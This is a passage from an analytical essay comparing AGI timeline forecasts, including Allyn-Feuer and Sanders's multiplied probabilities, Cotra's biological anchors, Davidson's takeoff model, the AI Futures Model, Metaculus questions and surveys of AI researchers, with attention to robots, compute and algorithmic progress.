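If wafers and power were independent, the chance of having enough of both would be 51% × 57%, or 29%. The estimate is 46% because an AGI that needs few chips also needs little electricity, so having enough of one makes having enough of the other more likely. Using 29% would have cut the final answer from 0.4% to 0.25%.

The same reasoning should link this step to running cost, but the estimate is less consistent here. A trillion hours a year at $25 an hour comes to $25 trillion. At 50 chips to a wafer and $2.50 an hour for each chip, the chips from one wafer cost about $1.1 million a year to run, so that budget covers about 23 million wafers. If the world needed 100 million, the cost step would already have failed, unless chips had also become much cheaper to make.

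The table nevertheless assigns three sevenths of the probability to cases that need 100 million wafers or more. Averaging only the four lower levels raises the average from 46% to 79% and the final answer to 0.7%. The change is small in absolute terms, but it illustrates how hard it is to condition a late step fully on the success of an earlier one.

### Regulation, war and other delays

Each of the last five probabilities is the chance that a given disruption does not push AGI past the deadline, even if the disruption occurs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where factories made nearly all the most advanced chips. They thought such a war would have a three-in-four chance of delaying AGI beyond 2042. That gives a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss the deadline, and so a 70% chance that it does not. They put the chance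 of a depression at 10% and halved it to get a 5% chance that one causes AGI to miss the deadline.

Even a short delay could push AGI past 2043 in this forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it, if it came by then at all, to come in the last five years before the deadline. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to assume a much lower risk of delay. The odds of delay therefore depend on the earlier steps, because faster progress on algorithms or chips would leave more time to recover from a setback.

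The order of the steps is also ambiguous. If the algorithms, chips and robots were all in place by 2043, a war could no longer delay them, so the first five probabilities make sense only as odds in a world without major disruptions. But some of the evidence for them, such as the slow progress of self-driving cars, comes from years that included a pandemic and a severe chip shortage. The estimate may therefore count some delays twice.

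### Changing one step at a time

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and to enter 100% for any step they consider unnecessary. Making a step certain divides the answer by that step's probability:

| Change | AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots certain | 0.67% |
| No delays from the last five steps | 1.1% |
| Both software steps certain | 1.7% |
| Running cost certain | 2.5% |
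| Running cost, and chips and power, certain | 5.4% |
| All three physical steps certain | 9% |

The robot step affects the estimate surprisingly little, given how often robots dominate arguments about physical work. Raising its probability from 60% to 100% would multiply the estimate by about 1.67, while raising the 16% for running cost to 100% would multiply it by more than six.

Leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI would make the robot step certain, but it would also reduce the number of chips needed. Only a fifth of the imagined trillion hours of work can be done without a body, so running the workforce would take about a fifth as many chips. The money set aside for robot bodies could also go to computing. A forecast of purely mental AGI should therefore be higher than 0.67%, which assumes only that good robots are guaranteed.

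They found it hard to get above 10% with any numbers they considered reasonable. In one scenario they called extreme, they doubled every software and hardware probability, capping each at 100%, and removed the chance that people or AI decide to slow progress. The product was about 14%.

### Whether the multiplication is fair

Long chains of probabilities have misled good forecasters before. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he got by multiplying a 50% chance at each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implied roughly an 80% chance of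 winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention.

Such high probabilities can look overconfident to people who have learned to distrust them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that people who refuse to use high probabilities can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, but they think they have avoided the error. They gave chip factories and power plants much higher odds than they otherwise would have, because people would build them much faster if AGI were close. They also lowered their odds of avoiding war and regulation, because rivals and governments would have more reason to act. Their 41% estimate for 2100 is further evidence that the method can produce high numbers, but it doesn't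 show that each step for 2043 is conditioned correctly, and the wafer calculation above suggests that at least one is not.

Multiplying the odds can also mislead because a good result in one step can make up for a bad one in another. If five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average can still be 50%. AGI may be more like the total. Very efficient algorithms would make up for ordinary chips, and very capable software could get useful work out of mediocre robots. The running-cost step allows for this by combining computing needs with hardware progress, but the rest of the chain mostly does not, because each step must succeed on its own.

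Some of the steps may also be optional. Faster-than-human learning, for example, matters only if the algorithms arrive late. If they arrived in 2030, machines would have 13 years to learn at human speed, and they would not have to learn every job from scratch. People learn to drive in tens of hours because they already know how to see, move and predict what others will do. Ten thousand copies of a system can also practise at the same time. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that copies practising in parallel make many of their attempts before any of them has learned from the others, which is slower than improving after every attempt.

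Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the objection that their chain of steps misses some routes to AGI by pointing out that the steps do not assume any particular type of algorithm or robot. Their only technical assumption is that computers will keep using silicon transistors. They put the chance of a replacement at about 0.3%, multiplying a 20% chance of inventing a better device by 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better and a 30% chance of manufacturing enough of it in time. Even if the true chance were several times higher, their overall estimate would hardly change.

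The most important disagreement is over whether early AI would speed up the later steps. An AI that could do research more cheaply than people could improve algorithms, chips and robots together, and nearly every number in the table would be too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this is unlikely to happen in time. They argue that steam engines helped mine coal for more steam engines, and computers helped design better computers, but neither caused a sudden jump in growth. They also argue that research is not short of clever people, since only a tiny fraction of them work on AI or chips, and that more intelligence would not let a company skip the three to five years it takes to build a chip factory.

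These replies are stronger for factories than for software. New algorithms need no construction time, and one that cuts computing needs tenfold also reduces the number of factories required. The point about clever people depends on AI researchers staying expensive. If they became cheap, companies could afford far more research than they can now. Timing also matters because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected even expensive AGI to arrive late in the period, leaving little time to build anything.

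### Another entry to the same contest

Another contest entry gave AGI by 2043 a 14% chance, with low and high estimates of 7% and 21%. It started from four earlier forecasts, including Davidson's, and scaled each linearly to a 2043 end date. The results ranged from 8% to 58%, with a weighted average of 24.8%. The entry then adjusted this average for factors that might speed up or delay AGI, such as new types of AI and the supply of cheap labour in poorer countries.

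The definition was also easier to meet because any one of three outcomes was enough, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required every step. AGI would count as having arrived if AI did most tasks at a cost competitive with a living wage in rich countries, sustained world economic growth of about 6% a year, or displaced workers on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Physical work therefore counted for less. The entry rated the physical side of cooking as moderately achievable for AI, and haircuts and car repair as harder. It treated the ability to handle many kinds of objects as an unlikely development that would bring AGI closer, not as a requirement for AGI.

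However, its starting figure is weak. One of the four forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2040, and the straight line through it would pass 100% in 2058. The higher answer comes from a looser definition and a different way of combining evidence, so it does not correct the 0.4%.

### The software and cost steps in 2026

Several of the tasks behind the 60% for algorithms look more achievable three years later. Driverless taxis are in commercial service and humanoid robots can run. For mental work, AI's progress in mathematics and software makes 60% by 2043 look too low. The evidence of progress is weaker for handling objects and for long, messy projects.

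The 40% for learning speed has aged in a similar way. Training on existing text and checkable problems was enough for models to learn mathematics and programming, without 20 years of practising one problem at a time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something close to this would be hard to arrange across the economy, and they were right that it is easiest where a computer can check the result. Robots are still limited by the speed of physical events, although Generalist's one-demonstration model suggests that they may not need many attempts at each task.

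Running cost has probably changed most. By the brain-based estimate, one human-equivalent AI needs at least 100,000 H100s. In early 2023, Nvidia was making the equivalent of about a million older chips a year, enough for at most ten such systems, yet ChatGPT had already gained 100 million users. The public can also now buy access to models that do expert mathematics, which would be impossible if each copy needed 100,000 chips. For a growing range of expert work, AI therefore needs far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain.

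That doesn't settle what AI would need for *all* work. A system that thinks for a long time or runs many copies of itself can use up the savings. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a system making a thousand calls a second to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, could cost over $100,000 an hour. But it is hard to justify still giving a 50% chance that AGI needs more computation than a whole brain. If it needs no more than a hundredth of a brain's computation, and the three lowest bands are equally likely, the chance of running it for under $25 an hour rises from 16% to 51%.

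Even that may be too cautious, because it treats the amount of computing that AGI needs as fixed but unknown. At the pace of algorithmic progress that 80,000 Hours estimates, a 100,000-fold reduction in that amount would take ten years, although the trend is for training models and may not apply equally to running them.

These changes make a large difference when multiplied. Suppose both software steps have a 90% chance, running cost has 51%, and chips and power have the 79% from the wafer calculation. If robots stay at 60% and the odds of the five delays are unchanged, the chance of AGI by 2043 is about 7%. Halving the combined risk of delay, on the grounds that there is now more slack, raises it to about 14%, which is within the judges' original range.

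Robots matter much more in this version. Setting the robot step to 100% added less than 0.3 percentage points to the 2023 estimate, but here it would raise the 14% to 23%. The 90% for software is reasonable only if the robot step includes the skills that robots still lack. A forecaster who counts them there might lower that step from 60% to 30%, which would bring the chance of AGI by 2043 back to about 7%.

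## Models that turn computing power and better algorithms into dates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave algorithms and hardware separate odds, and let one make up for the other only when estimating running cost. Other forecasters combine the two from the start into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, and estimate when developers will have enough of it to train AGI. The most influential model of this kind had a median of 2052 when it came out in 2020. A prominent successor now predicts that AI will take over AI research in 2027. Most of the error in the older date comes from one input, the speed at which algorithms improve.

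### Forecasts from hardware alone

Early forecasters relied mostly on hardware. In the 1960s and in a 1970 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good expected a machine more intelligent than any person by about the end of the twentieth century, but none appeared. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more explicit calculation in 1998, estimating that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching all of it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

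Nvidia's H100 chip, at about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, passed Moravec's mark on schedule, early in the decade. But the chip also needs a trained model to run, and training a model takes far more computing than running it. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a 2022 guide. One H100 would need about 80 years to perform that many operations.

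How much computing the brain does is still uncertain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

### From a gap to a date

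Later models ask about training instead. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Because the three multiply, it is easiest to count in factors of ten. The time until AGI is then a simple division:

years = factors of ten still needed ÷ factors of ten gained each year

In an invented example, AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, or six factors of ten more. Each year, spending doubles, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 8.4-fold a year, or 0.92 factors of ten, and reaches the required amount in about 6.5 years.

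| Change to the example | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6.49 |
| Chips improve at half the rate (1.18× a year) | 7.05 |
| Spending grows at half the rate (1.41× a year) | 7.75 |
| Algorithms improve at half the rate (1.73× a year) | 8.75 |
| Spending stops growing after three years | 8.18 |
| AGI needs ten times more effective compute | 7.57 |
| AGI needs a thousand times more | 9.74 |

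Halving the rate of algorithmic progress delays AGI the most, because algorithms account for just over half of the yearly progress. Chips account for less than a sixth, so halving their rate of improvement delays AGI by only about seven months.

Being wrong about the threshold matters less when progress is fast. At the pace in the example, each extra factor of ten in the threshold adds 13 months to the forecast. If effective compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, each factor of ten would add two and a half years.

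### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this method to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning a single model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast depended on how much computing power training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms, and on when a developer could afford it.

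Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Nobody could directly measure how much computing it might take to train something similar, so Cotra estimated it in six ways. Epoch AI gives the middle of each estimate and the weight Cotra assigned to it.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
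| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra measured it by how long a person would take to absorb the same data. The short range runs up to about 17 minutes, the medium range up to about 12 days and the long range up to about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

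Cotra gave little weight to the highest anchor, evolution, and the lowest, one human lifetime. The evolution figure assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode. Cotra raised the lifetime figure because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. That figure implied that AI should already have been close to transformative in 2020.

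To estimate how much computing developers could afford, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that the amount needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The model's probability of transformative AI was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

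The 2052 median is now outdated. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled annually. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The middle of Cotra's range requires roughly a trillion times as much compute as the best model of 2020, an increase that takes about 22 years at the expected pace and about 12 at the actual pace.

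Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that does not exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any of its other three main parts. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more left to improve.

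The biological part of the forecast, which attracted much of the criticism, mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that the result barely changes if a forecaster keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because that anchor lies near the middle of the range. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

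### Adding AI that speeds up its own development

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI short of AGI would help to build AGI. Davidson (2023) added this possibility in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The paper defines "takeoff" as the period between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

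Davidson's best guess was that the first would need 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms and the second 10³⁶, a gap of four factors of ten. Ordinary investment would raise effective compute by about half a factor of ten a year, which would close the gap in about eight years. A fuller simulation gave about 12 years when it left out AI's help with the work, because it included more bottlenecks, and about five years when it included that help.

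In each cycle, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, how many tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, which speeds up progress in algorithms and chips and leaves more money for the next training run. If AI takes over half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. Output could rise as much as eightfold if AI did its half in abundance, with the tasks that still need people limiting any further increase.

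Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in the biological anchors model, although both models used the same distribution for the training requirement. The model implied a 10% chance of reaching that point before 2030 and a 20% chance of not reaching it by 2070.

The date depended heavily on the threshold. Davidson calculated three cases, in which the gap between the two thresholds widened as the requirement rose:

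| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Gap, in factors of ten | All cognitive tasks automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2050 |

Across these cases, the date was about two years later for each tenfold increase in the training requirement. Faster algorithmic progress would have brought the date forward by two to five years, and letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer would have done so by about five. Davidson ranked the training requirement as the most important input for the length of takeoff and the gap between the two thresholds as the second.

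If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner. With the requirement fixed at 10³⁶ operations, a wider gap means that AI able to do a fifth of the work needs less computing, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with the remaining progress toward AGI. Because the gap is wider at higher requirements, the three dates are closer together than they would be with a fixed gap.

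These dates are also outdated. *Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. It also lowered the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 10³² operations, because AI could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. The rerun put full automation at around 2030, or 2035 in a cautious version.

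Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) extends this approach to the whole economy. In GATE, investors weigh future returns to decide how much to put into chips, research and other capital, whereas Davidson assumed how quickly investment would grow. Expanding quickly costs investors more. Computing power and better algorithms still combine into effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. GATE is mainly a tool for comparing scenarios, so it is more useful for studying how investment and automation reinforce each other than for estimating a single date.

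### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its model repeatedly in 2026. This model, too, simulates effective compute and accounts for AI speeding up research, but its first milestone is the automated coder, which is narrower than AGI. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the date forward. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They gave four main changes to the inputs, all related to METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that AI can complete at a given success rate:

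- They switched to a new version of METR's measurements, which showed a faster trend.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

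A rough calculation indicates how much the last two could matter. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. Needing one year instead of three saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. The full model does not use a constant doubling time, so these figures do not measure how much each contributed to the actual change. None of the four concerned robots or the supply of chips.

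They also considered evidence from outside the model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, an automated coder would arrive in 2028. They later put the figure at about 75%.

By August the authors had become less willing to rely on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues noted that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 2× means twice the normal pace, so the gain over working without AI is one, and the simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

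months = doubling time × log₂ [(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20×. Reaching 20× takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32×, the full model's typical value, adds less than four months. Starting from 1.2×, the upper end of what METR had measured in an experiment, adds about a year. Uncertainty about the current speed-up therefore matters more than uncertainty about the required one. Lifland and colleagues think METR's figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

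The same model can support very different forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an automated coder, after adjusting the model's output by judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

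They nearly agree on how soon it could happen, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart, mostly because they make different allowances for obstacles that the model omits.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

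Every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

One of their methods kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. That date deserves some caution because it comes from the small fraction of runs that matched an observation the model had mostly failed to predict. Requiring the runs also to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations without the full model gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028. METR's estimate is also wide, since METR would not have been surprised if progress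 were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### What the dates leave out

The hardware thresholds in these models are for training, and a developer able to train AGI could also run a great many copies of it. Davidson assumed that training would take 10³⁶ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁶ operations a second, both with 2020 algorithms. Chips that could finish the training in about four months could then run roughly ten trillion copies. If each copy instead needed 10²¹ operations a second, the upper end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain, the same chips could still run about 100 million, although such a demanding system would probably need more training too. This is why running cost, which lowered Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's overall forecast more than any other step, is hardly an obstacle in these models.

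Robots are a different matter.

| Model | What the date means | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | A developer can afford to train a transformative model | No separate robot stage |
| Davidson's model | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Outside the target, but limits growth |
| GATE | AI can do a given share of tasks | No separate robot stage |
| AI Futures Model | AI surpasses people at coding, then AI research, then virtually all cognitive tasks | Outside the target |

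Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, which could well involve physical work, and mentioned motor control as one of several problems that researchers might have to solve separately. But Cotra's model forecasts when training becomes affordable, and it includes no time for designing or manufacturing robots. If the AI's effects depended on robots, they would come after the forecast date.

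Davidson defined cognitive tasks more explicitly, as any part of a job that the brain does or that somebody could do remotely. For a plumber, that includes making sense of what is under the sink but not turning the wrench. The model also assumes that a fixed share of tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. Davidson guessed that with unlimited AGI but no additional machines, the economy would grow only about sixfold. Physical limits therefore affect how much AGI could accomplish, but the model's date for AGI does not depend on robots that can do manual work.

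GATE has one scale for all tasks. A forecaster could set it so that full automation includes manual work, but that would assume that sufficient effective compute also brings enough capable robots.

The AI Futures milestones exclude manual work. Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If such a system arrived in 2027, it would be like the earlier example of an AI that could do every desk job but had no hands. The model also omits AI's effect on chip research and production. To adjust for this, Halstead caps the length of the step from automated coding to expert-level AI in some simulations, and Lifland speeds that step up.

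A forecaster whose definition of AGI requires robots must therefore also estimate progress in robotics, and decide whether robots will advance alongside the software or after it.

### Threshold, trends and trade-offs

Critics of these models doubt that anyone can know the threshold. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, and even at 10.7-fold growth a year that range takes almost 13 years to cross. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on the date. If today's methods would work given enough computing, AGI should arrive by roughly the time that amount becomes affordable, and another method could only bring it forward. The 2052 median now looks too late, which is consistent with this view.

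AI progress also provides more evidence about the threshold. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Two years later, the first signs of useful AI research led to a ten-thousandfold reduction in the estimated requirement.

However, such evidence is hard to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for its predecessor. But the plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

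A second objection is that the trends may not last. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has such background assumptions and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before chip progress ends. Nostalgebraist's warning that the forecast for algorithms had very little evidence behind it proved more important, though it was made almost in passing.

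Spending is the trend most certain to slow. If it doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and the supply of chips and power may limit it sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and the research workforce to slow, leaving aside any help from AI. In the invented example, AGI arrived about 20 months later when spending stopped growing after three years. The delay would be longer if progress in algorithms depended on ever larger experiments, as Davidson's model allows. Past errors in these models have mostly made the dates too late, but that does not show that future trends will hold.

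The deepest disagreement is over whether algorithms and computing power can substitute for each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI would probably need a new kind of method, much as nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing designs. Such a change could not be measured as a gain in efficiency. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disputes that Cotra's model assumes AGI will come from current methods. Astral Codex Ten adds that no such change has occurred since 2020. The biggest change, letting models think for longer before answering, altered the trend in time horizons from about 2024 but was too small to overturn the model.

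Even without a break in either trend, growth in computing power is hard to separate from algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, and anyone measuring from outside would record that work entirely as growth in computing power. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve therefore depend on what they count, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that most put the gain in pretraining at several-fold a year. Mislabelling matters little while both trends continue, but if chip supply stalled, a forecaster would need to know which improvements could continue without more chips.

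The models mostly leave out a third input, data. Davidson did not model it, and Lifland and colleagues assume that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland and colleagues also call the idea that a single measure of training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

A model can also estimate a separate date for each ingredient. Epoch AI describes one for whole brain emulation, which would mean copying a human brain in software. It estimates when computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will each be sufficient and takes the latest date, so more computing power cannot make up for inadequate scanning. The model's median date is 2064. It treats the ingredients as independent, although progress in scanning would probably help neuroscience.

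Extra computing power may not make up for robots' lack of practice in the physical world, so robots may have more in common with the brain scan than with a language model. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms comes largely from work on language models, so forecasters cannot assume it applies to manual skill.

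## Surveys and forecasting platforms, with and without physical work

The computing-power models give no separate date for robots. Surveys and forecasting platforms can include robots by putting physical work into the definition of AGI, but comparing their results does not clearly show how much later people expect AGI to arrive if it must do physical work. One panel of experts left physical work out and gave a median of 2050, while forecasters whose definition includes a robot task gave an earlier median, 2030. Wording and the choice of respondents can shift the median by decades, which hides most of the effect of including physical work.

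### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus, an online platform that combines the answers into a community median. Two of its AGI questions have run since 2020. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has no robot test. It requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, work out what ambiguous sentences mean, score well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. The stronger one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), also requires a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions.

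In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weaker question (about 1,800 forecasters) and November 2030 for the stronger one (about 1,900).

The stronger question's other tests are also harder, so the gap of three years and two months does not isolate the delay forecasters expect from robots. Its conversation test lasts two hours, uses text, images and sound, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also do well in every subject of a broad exam and solve most of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. A system could meet the weaker question's criteria and fail the stronger question's on these tests alone, without attempting the model car task.

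The median forecast implies a 50% chance that some system will have passed every test, including the robot test of building a car, by November 2030. Without the robot test, the chance would be between 50% and 100%. It would stay at 50% if any system that passed the mental tests could also build the car, and it would reach 100% if some system were certain to pass the mental tests by then. If passing the mental tests and building the car were independent and equally likely, each would have a 71% chance, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

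Another Metaculus forecast makes the gap even harder to interpret. The median time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Added to September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger question. A superintelligence might be unable to assemble a model car if nobody had given it a suitable body. But only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and adding medians is unreliable.

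The medians have also moved a good deal:

| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Between February and October 2025, the stronger question's median moved later by three years and two months, which is also the current gap between the two questions' medians. Over the following year it moved most of the way back. Forecasters have also become more certain. In October 2025 the middle half of the probability ran from late 2028 to mid 2045, a span of almost 17 years. It now runs from March 2028 to October 2036, less than nine years.

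The weaker question's median moved by only six weeks in the same year, although AI became far better at mathematics and software. Current models can easily pass a school-level mathematics exam, so much of the remaining doubt is probably about whether somebody will run all the required tests on one system and announce the result. Forecasters placed a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either some of them had not updated their forecasts, or they thought an existing system would qualify if somebody tested it.

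Better robots could explain the narrowing gap between the questions, but the gap would also narrow if forecasters had only become more confident about the long conversation and the programming problems.

Metaculus forecasters expect many Americans to still be working five years after AGI. Their median forecast is that about 40% of adults will be in work, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people answered, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 18% to 56%.

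### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A survey of AI researchers found a much larger gap. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group of 1,714 forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group of 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

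Both definitions include physical work, such as the task of installing a boiler or the occupation of plumbing. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should nearly match, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job made up of those tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are much closer.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group had just considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named another they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.

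Some researchers may also have forecast adoption, although the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". The two are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues do so when they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Most relevant to robots, the researchers may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The 69 years would then partly reflect how long they expected robots to take. However, many of them named desk jobs as the last to be automated, which would be odd if they thought robots would delay full automation for decades. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). Surgeons and nurses do work with their hands, but neither construction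 nor repair work made the top five.

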